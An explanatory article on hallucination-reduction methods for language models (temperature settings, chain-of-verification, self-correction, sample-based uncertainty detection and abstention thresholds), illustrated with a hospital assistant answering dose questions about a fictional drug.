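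With long documents, temperature 0 can also leave a model repeating the same text until it reaches the limit on output length. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, so if that token continues the loop, the model keeps repeating itself. Random sampling will eventually pick a different token and break the loop.

Roig found almost no loops at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B looped in 14.1% of its answers at temperature 0, 10.6% at 0.4, 6.3% at 0.7 and 2.1% at 1. At a rate of 14.1%, about 140 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly questions would get no usable answer. Larger models looped less, but their rates also fell as temperature rose. With 200,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.7 looped in 2.6% of its answers at temperature 0 and 0.05% at temperature 1.

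A loop is less dangerous than a false dose because it is easier to notice. For long documents, Roig suggests a middle setting of 0.4 or 0.7. Some software offers a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Roig mentions it as a possible alternative but did not test it.

### False answers that come back

If most hallucinations were unlucky draws, a model would usually give a different answer when asked again. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Paradox* on confident errors by two small models. They took 1,000 wrong trivia answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, then drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

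| Temperature | Same false answer, Mistral-7B | Same false answer, Qwen3-8B | Right answer, Mistral-7B | Right answer, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 87% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 72% | 7% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 50% | 12% | 11% |

Changing the temperature does little to correct an error of this kind. At temperature 1, Mistral-7B changed its original answer more than half the time but gave the right one only 12% of the time, so raising the temperature mostly replaced one false answer with another. Lowering it made the model more likely to repeat its original answer.

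Such errors are a minority, at least for these models. In the study's main results, about 11% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen3-8B's met the 0.95 threshold. Less confident errors presumably vary more between draws, so temperature has more effect on them. The models answered from memory, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that is given a guideline to consult.

To investigate where the confidence comes from, Huang and colleagues also put 22,267 questions to two versions of each of five models: the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The base versions made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, compared with between 560 and 2,061 for the instruction-following versions. The further training widened the top token's lead over its rivals, which is also what a low temperature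 does. Temperature may have so little effect on chatbots partly because their training has already done much of what a lower setting would do.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the same question often still produces different answers because the logits can change slightly between runs.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. A language model does an enormous number of such additions for every token, and although it keeps more digits, their order can still change the result.

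The order of the additions changes because a server saves time by handling several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the programs on the server's chips split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A nurse's question might share a batch with two others at night and with thirty at noon, and produce slightly different logits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that rounding alone doesn't fully explain the differences, since the same batch can give exactly the same result each time, but a user can't control which batch a question lands in.

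The difference is usually too small to matter. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that if "40" and "20" are nearly tied, a change in the last digit of their scores can swap them. Every later token then follows from a different dose. So the answers that change between runs at temperature 0 tend to be those where the top tokens were nearly tied at some point.

In Roig's data, Qwen3 235B at temperature 0 fabricated in 24.0% of cases on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip, a difference about as large as the typical effect of changing the temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated in 14.4% of cases on one platform and 6.4% on another. Roig suspects that the cause was two versions of the serving software, about two months apart.

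At temperature 0, software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size helps keep answers identical. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws, doesn't help, because there are no random draws at that setting. Researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab released such programs in 2025, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), some serving software has begun to adopt them. A hospital that runs its own model could use them, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the vendor. If that hospital needs identical answers to a common question, it would do better to store an approved answer and return that.

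### Models that don't accept the setting

Builders can't set the temperature on many recent models, especially reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

OpenAI's system rejected one developer's request to run GPT-5 nano at a temperature of 0.1. According to the error message, which the developer posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, only the default value of 1 was allowed. Another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, has a table that users compiled by testing. In it, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off.

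Anthropic removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7, along with top-k and top-p, according to a guide from OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Top-k limits the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. The guide warns that Opus 4.7 will ignore all three settings. This is worse than an error message, because a team could set the temperature to 0, see no error and believe that it had made the system more predictable.

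Google still let users change the temperature for Gemini 3 but strongly recommended leaving it at 1. In guidance quoted by Fan and colleagues, Google warned that lower values could cause loops or worse performance, particularly on mathematics and reasoning. That fits with the loops Roig found. Reasoning models may be more prone to loops because they write so much text before they answer.

All three companies have since released newer models, and the rules can change with each version. A builder should check the documentation for the exact model in use, then send the same open-ended question several times at the lowest and highest temperatures allowed. If the answers vary just as much at both, the setting probably has no effect.

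### When to lower it

A low temperature suits tasks with one right output, where variety can only make the result worse. Extraction is the clearest case. If the hospital wants to copy the drug, amount, unit and frequency from a discharge letter into a database, it has no reason to sample anything but the most probable token.

Sorting text into fixed categories is similar. *Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets* describes a test in which GPT-4 rated the suicide risk in Chinese social media posts. With examples in its instructions, the model's F1 score on high-risk posts was 83% at temperature 0.1 and 70% at 0.9. F1 combines the share of high-risk posts that the model found with the share of its warnings that were right. Without examples, the gap was under 4 points. Both gaps are larger than those Roig found for most models, so a low setting seems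 worth trying for this kind of work.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always make a difference. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* reports on models that corrected transcripts of spoken nursing notes. Four Claude models and GPT-4.1 did about equally well at every temperature tested. GPT-4o did best at 0.6, but by a margin too small to matter in practice.

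A low temperature also suits fixed formats, because one odd token can stop another program from reading the output. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that writes three-sentence summaries at a temperature of 0.2. To keep the numbers right, the system relies on a separate filter rather than on the temperature. The filter rejects any summary with a number that it can't trace to the patient data in the prompt, and another check rejects summaries that depart from the three-sentence format. The filter would stop an invented blood pressure reading, but not a wrong interpretation of a real one.

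A low temperature is a poor choice for methods that compare several answers to the same question, because those methods need the answers to vary. It is also risky with very long documents, where repetition loops are more common.

The remaining use of temperature 0 is in repeatable tests. If a team changes one line of its instructions and wants to see the effect, temperature 0 removes most of the random variation between the two runs. This doesn't replace testing at the live setting, because a test at temperature 0 shows only one answer per question, and a live system running at 0.7 may give users answers the team never saw.

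## Having the model check its own draft

A model that gets a fact wrong in a long answer will sometimes get it right when asked about that fact alone. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2024) describes the best-known method built on this. The model writes questions that check the facts in its own draft, answers them separately, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, ChatGPT includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where each was born, it answers Chicago and Boston.

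### The four steps

Suppose a nurse asks how an adult with poor kidney function should take tarvedine.

1. **Draft.** The model writes: "Adults with poor kidney function take 40 mg twice a day. Nobody should take more than 120 mg in a day."
2. **Questions.** The model receives the nurse's question and the draft, and writes two check questions: "What dose of tarvedine do adults with poor kidney function take?" and "What is the most tarvedine a person may take in a day?"
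3. **Answers.** The model answers each question in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. It gives "20 mg twice a day" and "120 mg".
4. **Revision.** The model compares these answers with the draft, finds that the first claim conflicts, and changes 40 mg to 20 mg.

In the original method, the model answers the check questions from memory. That would be useless for the hospital's internal guidelines, so the hospital has to put the guideline page into each check prompt. Even then, the chain will confirm the page's 120 mg maximum, which the manufacturer has since lowered.

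The wording of the check questions affects how well checking works. A yes/no question such as "Is the dose 40 mg twice a day?" can lead the model to agree. On a task that asked for lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that 22% of the listed items were right when the model checked its draft with open questions, 19% with yes/no questions, and 16% with a fixed template ("Does X answer the question?").

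### Keeping the draft out of sight

If the draft is in the prompt when the model answers a check question, the "40 mg" in it makes "40" a more likely answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared several versions of the chain. The scores below are for biographies written by Llama 65B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each score is the share of claims that FActScore rated as supported.

| Version | How the model answers the check questions | Supported claims |
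|---|---|---|
| No chain | – | 55.9% |
| Joint | In the same prompt that writes them, with the draft in view | 60.8% |
| Two-step | All together in a new prompt, without the draft | not tested |
| Factored | Each in its own prompt, without the draft | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | As in factored, and then a further prompt per question compares the answer with the draft | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft added about 3 points here, and the explicit comparison added almost 8. A builder who hides the draft but leaves the model to notice conflicts while it rewrites may therefore miss most of the benefit. Hiding the draft helped more on the list task, where 15% of the items were right with the joint version and 22% with the factored one.

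### What the chain removed, and what it lost

The main experiments all used Llama 65B, without documents to consult, on four tasks. The first was 56 list questions built from the Wikidata database ("Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?"), and the second was 55 harder list questions built from Wikipedia categories, such as orchids found only in Vietnam. The third was 418 questions from MultiSpanQA, each with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when. The fourth was the biographies.

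| Task and version | Score before | Score after | Correct items per answer | Wrong items per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, two-step | 17% right | 36% right | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Wikipedia category lists, factored | 12% right | 22% right | 0.55 → 0.52 | 4.05 → 1.52 |
| MultiSpanQA, factored | F1 of 0.39 | F1 of 0.48 | – | – |
| Biographies, factor and revise | 55.9% supported | 71.4% supported | 9.3 → 8.8 (calculated) | 7.3 → 3.5 (calculated) |

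The method did best on the biographies, where it halved the unsupported claims and lost only about one supported claim in twenty. On the Wikidata lists it removed 77% of the wrong names, but also 36% of the correct ones, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call "a relatively small reduction". That seems generous, especially since nearly two thirds of the remaining names were wrong. On MultiSpanQA both precision and recall rose, so the method must have added some right answers as well as deleting wrong ones.

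They explain the gains with a comparison from the Wikidata task. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. The two tasks differ in difficulty, since it is easier to say where Hillary Clinton was born than to name several politicians born in New York, and the chain exploits that difference. The difference also explains one of the chain's limits, which is that PerplexityAI, a product with web search, still did better on people about whom little has been written.

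### Newer models

Llama 65B dates from 2023 and had no training in following instructions. Later tests of the chain are less favourable.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) tested the factor-and-revise version on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the score fell by 0.5 to 2.5 points on three sets of questions and rose by 0.6 on biographies. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell on all four sets, in the worst case from 63.1 to 44.1. The checked answers were often precise but short, and the scoring rewarded length because full marks for recall required between 31 and 55 supported claims, depending on the set. A nurse asking about tarvedine doesn't need 31 facts, so the scores probably understate how useful the method would be to the hospital. Still, GPT-4o preferred the checked answers to the larger model's unchecked ones only 31–39%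 of the time.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured two rates that are more useful to a builder. On three difficult question sets, the chain corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model was right to begin with. With a starting accuracy $a$, a correction rate $f$ and a spoiling rate $s$, accuracy changes by

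$$(1-a)f - as,$$

which is positive only if $a < f/(f+s)$. For these rates the limit is about 84%.

The hospital's assistant is above that limit. It gives 860 right answers and 100 wrong ones a month. At these rates, the chain would correct 41 of the wrong answers but make about 65 of the right ones wrong, leaving 124 wrong. To break even, it would have to make fewer than 4.7% of the right answers wrong. The chain might well manage that, since routine questions with a guideline page attached are easier than exam questions, but the hospital would have to measure the rate.

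Tie and colleagues' averages across models fit this pattern. The chain raised accuracy from 19% to 37% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but lowered it from 80.0% to 78.5% on commonsense questions. The GPQA gain may be inflated, because the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among the set's usual four options, which suggests a poor first prompt. None of these studies tested the chain on a leading 2026 model, so its value for those models is uncertain.

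### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Even when a chain hides the draft from the model, the model can repeat an error it has learned. A model that learned the old 60 mg dose will probably give it in both the draft and the check, and the nurse then gets a wrong dose that has passed a check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for engineering, where details are specialised and change often. The objection is serious, given how often confident errors recurred in the resampling experiment at low temperatures.

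Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, made a broader case against self-correction. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school maths problems. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, probably because the wrong options sounded plausible and being asked to look for problems led it to switch to them.

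Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same kinds of test, and Huang and colleagues found out why. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which let the model keep guessing until it was right. GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the commonsense questions this way. Another study had used a weak first prompt for a task that involved writing text containing a set of given words, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without correction, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. A builder should try improving the first prompt before adding a second pass.

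The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no convincing evidence that prompting alone makes models correct themselves on general tasks. They treat Chain-of-Verification as an exception because a model can check a list of politicians by checking each one's birthplace separately, which is easy. They also conclude that the difficulty is in finding the error, since models revise well once they have reliable feedback on what is wrong.

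The two studies partly tested different things. Huang and colleagues showed the model its whole answer and asked it to find problems, mostly on questions with a single answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues hid the draft from the model and split it into parts.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested how much self-correction depends on answers being easy to check, using newer models and a plain request to revise. One task was a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. A solution is hard to find but quick to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On expert multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same model's accuracy rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%. It kept fewer than a quarter of its original right answers and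 gained others, so its revision was not much better than a fresh guess. Across the subtasks of another benchmark, self-correction helped more where answers were easier to verify.

A 2026 study by Li, cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models did, because the errors they still made were deeper.

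For the hospital, the objection holds for claims that the model makes consistently and the guidelines don't settle, while the reply holds for slips, such as giving the ordinary adult dose when the kidney rule is in the text the model was given. Before building a chain, a builder can find out which kind of error is more common by taking the wrong answers from the local test, writing a check question for each false claim, and asking the model those questions without showing it the draft. The share that the model answers correctly is a rough upper estimate of $f$. Doing the same with a sample of right answers gives a rough estimate of $s$.

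### Checking as part of the model

Reasoning models already do some of this checking, because they may drop a first guess while writing their intermediate steps. In Calderon and colleagues' test, models that reasoned first recalled many facts that they could not recall directly.

An added self-check therefore helps less. On open-ended questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found that a second pass cut DeepSeek V3.1's errors by 18% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's by only 7%. Tie and colleagues saw little change from self-correction in DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model. Reasoning differs from a factored chain in that the first guess stays in the model's context while it writes the rest, as in the joint version, and this may matter.

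*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFY, which trains a model to run a short verification chain before every answer. To make the training examples, the model answers a trivia question, and a larger model writes a check question about the same fact. The first model answers the check question without seeing its earlier answer, then uses the result to answer the original question again. The example ends with the answer if the model's two answers to the original question agree, and with the model declining to answer if they conflict. Some examples contain the model's false answers, so training skips those passages when updating the parameters, so that the model learns to check its answers without learning the errors.

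In one VeriFY example, the question is who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. The model first answers Eisenhower, then Truman when it checks itself. Truman is right, but the model has been trained to treat conflicting answers as a sign of ignorance, so it replies that it doesn't know. Chain-of-Verification would instead try to correct the first answer.

The table compares VeriFY with two other methods that let a model decline to answer. Knowledge probing trains the model to decline questions of the kind it used to get wrong. With self-consistency, the model answers each question several times and declines if the answers disagree. Figures are percentages of all questions in the trivia test.

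| Method | Gemma-2-9B, right | Gemma-2-9B, wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 79.9 | 14.8 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 70.2 | 9.5 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 58.4 | 2.1 |
| VeriFY (one version) | 74.7 | 10.0 | 75.8 | 9.7 |

For Gemma, VeriFY removed more than half of the wrong answers, while right answers fell by only 2.3 points. It barely beat self-consistency, but it doesn't need repeated sampling. For Llama, VeriFY is clearly better than knowledge probing. It also beats self-consistency unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. In that case, self-consistency is better, even though it declined nearly 40% of the questions.

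Like other self-checks, VeriFY is weak against errors that the model repeats when checked. Altinisik and colleagues discarded every training example in which the model gave a false answer and then repeated it, so the training doesn't cover those errors. The gains also shrank on harder questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, a VeriFY-trained Gemma-2-9B was still wrong 44% of the time when it answered rather than declined. Training examples from one model also don't simply transfer to another. Qwen2.5-7B answered almost every question after training on examples from Gemma-2-9B. All the models tested had 12 billion parameters or fewer.

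Training for factuality has a mixed record more generally. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five other methods and could not fully reproduce the results of any. On a common set of tests, none of the five did significantly better than the model without factuality training, except in two cases on long answers. KnowRL's published score on short questions had improved largely because the model declined to answer most of them and the metric excluded refusals. If a vendor says it has trained a model to hallucinate less, a buyer should ask how many correct answers the model stopped giving.

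### A different model as the checker

A model from another company might catch false claims that a model can't detect in its own draft, because the two were trained differently and presumably have different gaps. But their training data includes much of the same web text, so both may have learned the false claim that Edison alone invented the light bulb.

There is little direct evidence on whether a second model checks a draft better than the model that wrote it. Dhuliawala and colleagues had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, run chain-of-verification on biographies that GPT-3 had drafted. The share of supported claims rose from 45.3% to 68.6%, while the average number of claims fell from 15.6 to 9.0. InstructGPT scored only 41.1% when it wrote biographies itself, so a useful checker doesn't have to be a better writer. But they did not test GPT-3 as its own checker,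 so the experiment doesn't show how much using a second model helped. Kamoi and colleagues describe several studies in which a small model trained to give feedback corrected the work of a larger one.

Having copies of the same model debate their answers can be less accurate than taking a majority vote. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems over two rounds, using nine responses per problem, and 83.0% of the final answers were correct. A majority vote over nine separate answers was correct on 88.2% of problems.

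If the hospital's own model repeats 60 of its 100 monthly errors when it checks itself, and a different model would repeat only 30, the different model would catch 70 errors instead of 40. But if it gets the check question wrong for 10% of the 860 right answers, it would also dispute 86 of those, and a system that always sided with the checker would replace them with wrong answers. It would be safer to send each disputed answer to a pharmacist with the guideline page attached. The pharmacist would then review 156 answers a month, or about five a day.

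### What a ten-claim answer costs

The factor-and-revise version needs one call for the draft, one per sentence to write the check questions, one per claim to answer them and one per claim to compare the answer with the draft. For a response with ten claims in five sentences, that is $1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26$ calls, or 27 if the final rewrite is a separate call. A plain factored chain can handle the same response in 13 calls (one for the draft, one for all the questions, ten for the answers and one for the rewrite), and the two-step version takes four.

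The number of tokens depends on the prompts. Suppose the nurse's question takes 50 tokens, the draft and final answer take 200 each, and every prompt includes 300 tokens of instructions and examples. The 27 calls then use about 11,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, compared with 350 and 200 for the draft alone. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the checked answer costs about twelve times as much as the unchecked one. Including a 1,000-token guideline page in each of the ten answering prompts would add 10,000 input tokens, though many vendors charge less for text that repeats between prompts.

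Putting all the steps into one call takes much less compute than making separate calls. In Tie and colleagues' tests on maths problems, a one-call version of the chain used an average of 2,019 tokens, compared with 791 without the chain, and accuracy rose from 68.5% to 75.0%. In a single call, the model can see its draft throughout, as in the joint version.

The delay grows less than the bill, because the calls within each stage can run at the same time. If the draft and the rewrite take four seconds each and every short call takes one, the whole chain takes 11 seconds, or 33 if the calls run one after another. The wait will feel longer than that to the nurse, because a checked answer can't start to appear on the screen until the comparisons finish, seven seconds in, whereas an unchecked one can appear as the model writes it.

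Most of these calls check claims that don't matter much. If the hospital checks only the dose, the chain needs five calls: draft, question, answer, comparison and rewrite. The hospital can skip the rewrite if the comparison finds no conflict, which also removes one chance of introducing an error into a correct answer.

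## Sampling several answers and declining to answer

Another way to check an answer is to ask the same question several times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

A model that hasn't learned a date tends to spread its probability over many plausible dates, so its answers differ when it is sampled repeatedly. If it has learned the date well, it puts most of the probability on one answer and usually repeats it. Disagreement between samples is therefore a sign that the model is making up the answer, and a system can measure it without any reference documents.

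The samples need a temperature above 0, because at 0 they would be almost identical whether the answer was correct or made up. In the resampling study, even false answers mostly came back unchanged at a temperature of 0.2. The system can show the nurse an answer written at a low temperature and draw the samples at temperature 1 only for the check.

### Comparing an answer with its samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) is one of the founding methods. The model writes its main answer at temperature 0, then 20 more at temperature 1. For each sentence $i$ of the main answer, a model reads the samples one at a time and judges whether each supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the $N$ samples:

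$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 5 of the 20 samples support a sentence, 13 don't and 2 are unclear, the score is $(13 + 1)/20 = 0.70$. Scoring a five-sentence answer takes 20 extra answers and 100 judgements. A version that needs less compute uses a small model trained to recognise when one text contradicts another to make the judgements.

On biographies written by GPT-3, the two versions scored 93.4 and 92.5. The score is roughly the percentage of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over settings that range from flagging a few sentences to flagging all of them. These scores look better than they are because 73% of the sentences were false, so random flagging would have scored 73. In the hospital, where about 10% of answers are wrong, random flagging would score about 10, and the same detector would raise far more false alarms for every error it caught.

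### Grouping answers by meaning

Samples can differ in wording and still agree. "40 mg twice a day" and "one 40 mg dose every 12 hours" are the same answer, but a measure based on exact words would count them as two. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring how much they varied.

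Their system draws ten answers at temperature 1. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges with the question in view. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. The simplest version estimates it as the share of samples in that group. This performs about as well as the version based on token probabilities, and it works with models whose vendors hide those probabilities.

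Suppose a nurse asks how long tarvedine stays in the blood, which the guidelines don't cover. Seven samples give 9 hours, two give 14 hours and one gives 30 hours. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten samples that all differed would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The score is coarse, because a group with seven of ten samples could have a true probability anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

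Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five sets of questions. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. Showing the model its own samples and asking whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

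The test on longer texts used 150 claims taken from biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again did better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

The system can group answers incorrectly. When some samples dated the launch of a television service to "1 October 1998" and others to "1998", it put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. Having the assistant answer in a fixed format, as in the dose tests, would avoid much of this problem.

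Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.55, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Four versions of SelfCheckGPT ranged from 0.33 to 0.77.

Su and colleagues found that these detectors often mistake varied phrasing for doubt. One model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, but adding some of the band's history set off a false alarm. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, had asked for a single brief sentence. The implementation may also matter. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) reports a score of 0.71 for semantic entropy on trivia with a similar Llama model, while Su and colleagues measured 0.53. Builders should sample short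 answers or split long ones into claims, and should test the detector on their own questions before trusting a published score.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Now suppose that the model learned the old 60 mg dose of tarvedine, and all ten samples give it. There is only one group, so the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, exactly as for a fact that the model knows perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address errors of this kind. (They use "confabulation" for the unstable errors that it does catch. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that persist however one asks.)

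Liew and colleagues drew five answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions on which a model's answers were highly consistent, whether right or wrong. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71 for two Llama models.

Their own method scored between 0.70 and 0.78. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, then measures how much this changes the gradient, the adjustment that training would make to the parameters. The theory is that a fact learned from many different texts is stable under such noise, while a memorised error is not.

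The method needs extra computation and access to the model's parameters. It may also flag rare but true facts, because models memorise those in much the same way. It looks for a name in the answer, so it would need changes to check a dose.

Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors and found that persistent errors were harder to detect when the model was allowed to decline to answer. When the instructions required an answer, the detectors missed 34% of the errors that survived every rewording. When some of the instructions invited the model to admit uncertainty, far fewer such errors remained, but the detectors missed 50% of them. If this holds more widely, models that are better at admitting ignorance will make fewer persistent errors, but sampling will miss a larger share of them.

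### Internal states and documents

Some methods avoid generating ten samples by reading the model's internal activations while it writes a single answer. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on answers already marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.69 and did worse on kinds of question that it had not trained on. In Su and colleagues' tests, a method of this type called MIND scored 0.80 on one set of questions with Llama but 0.56 on the same set with Qwen. However, Kim and colleagues compared uncertainty signals and found that internal ones were the best at detecting persistent errors. A hospital can use these methods if it runs its own open-weight model, but not if it rents a model over the internet.

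Document checks and uncertainty signals fail for different reasons. A document check can catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, but it has little evidence to use if the search finds nothing relevant. Su and colleagues ran both kinds of check on the same answers. When one method misjudged an answer, a method of the other kind got it right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind. Averaging the two scores also helped. On trivia answers from Qwen, the AUROC was 0.81 for a document check, 0.70 for a measure of token uncertainty, and 0.86 for their average.

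Another method checks documents first and uses uncertainty only when the search finds no evidence. It did well on most question sets, but with Qwen it was no better than chance on one set of multi-step questions. The hospital shouldn't use uncertainty as a fallback in this way. If the guidelines don't mention how long tarvedine stays in the blood, the assistant should decline to answer, even if its samples agree.

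### Why models guess

A detector ranks answers by risk, which reduces errors only if the system then withholds the risky ones or sends them to a person. A model could also decline to answer on its own, but Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing both push it to guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first considers the initial training on large amounts of text. Any model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. The paper proves that the rate at which the model generates errors must be at least roughly twice its error rate on this classification task. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the model can't classify statements well when the text barely covers them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of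 birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but on most tests that answer scores no higher than a wrong one. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p$ is above 0. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

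OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing those incentives cause. Some newer leaderboards, including AA-Omniscience, already subtract points for wrong answers.

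### A rule for when to answer

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer.

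The hospital can use the same formula to choose its own threshold. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is $t = k/(1+k)$. For a question about where to find a form, $k$ might be 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. For a question about a dose, it might be 19, which gives 95%.

The rule works only if the confidence figure is accurate, and the confidence models report often isn't. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found almost no correlation between reported confidence and accuracy (−0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5).

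The hospital can also estimate $p$ from agreement between samples. Seven matching samples out of ten suggest 0.7, which is below a threshold of 0.75. But the level of agreement can differ from the chance of being right, as the ten identical answers of 60 mg show. The hospital should use the answers its pharmacists have already labelled to work out how often those with seven matching samples were right. If 60% were right, it should compare 0.6 with the threshold.

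### What declining costs

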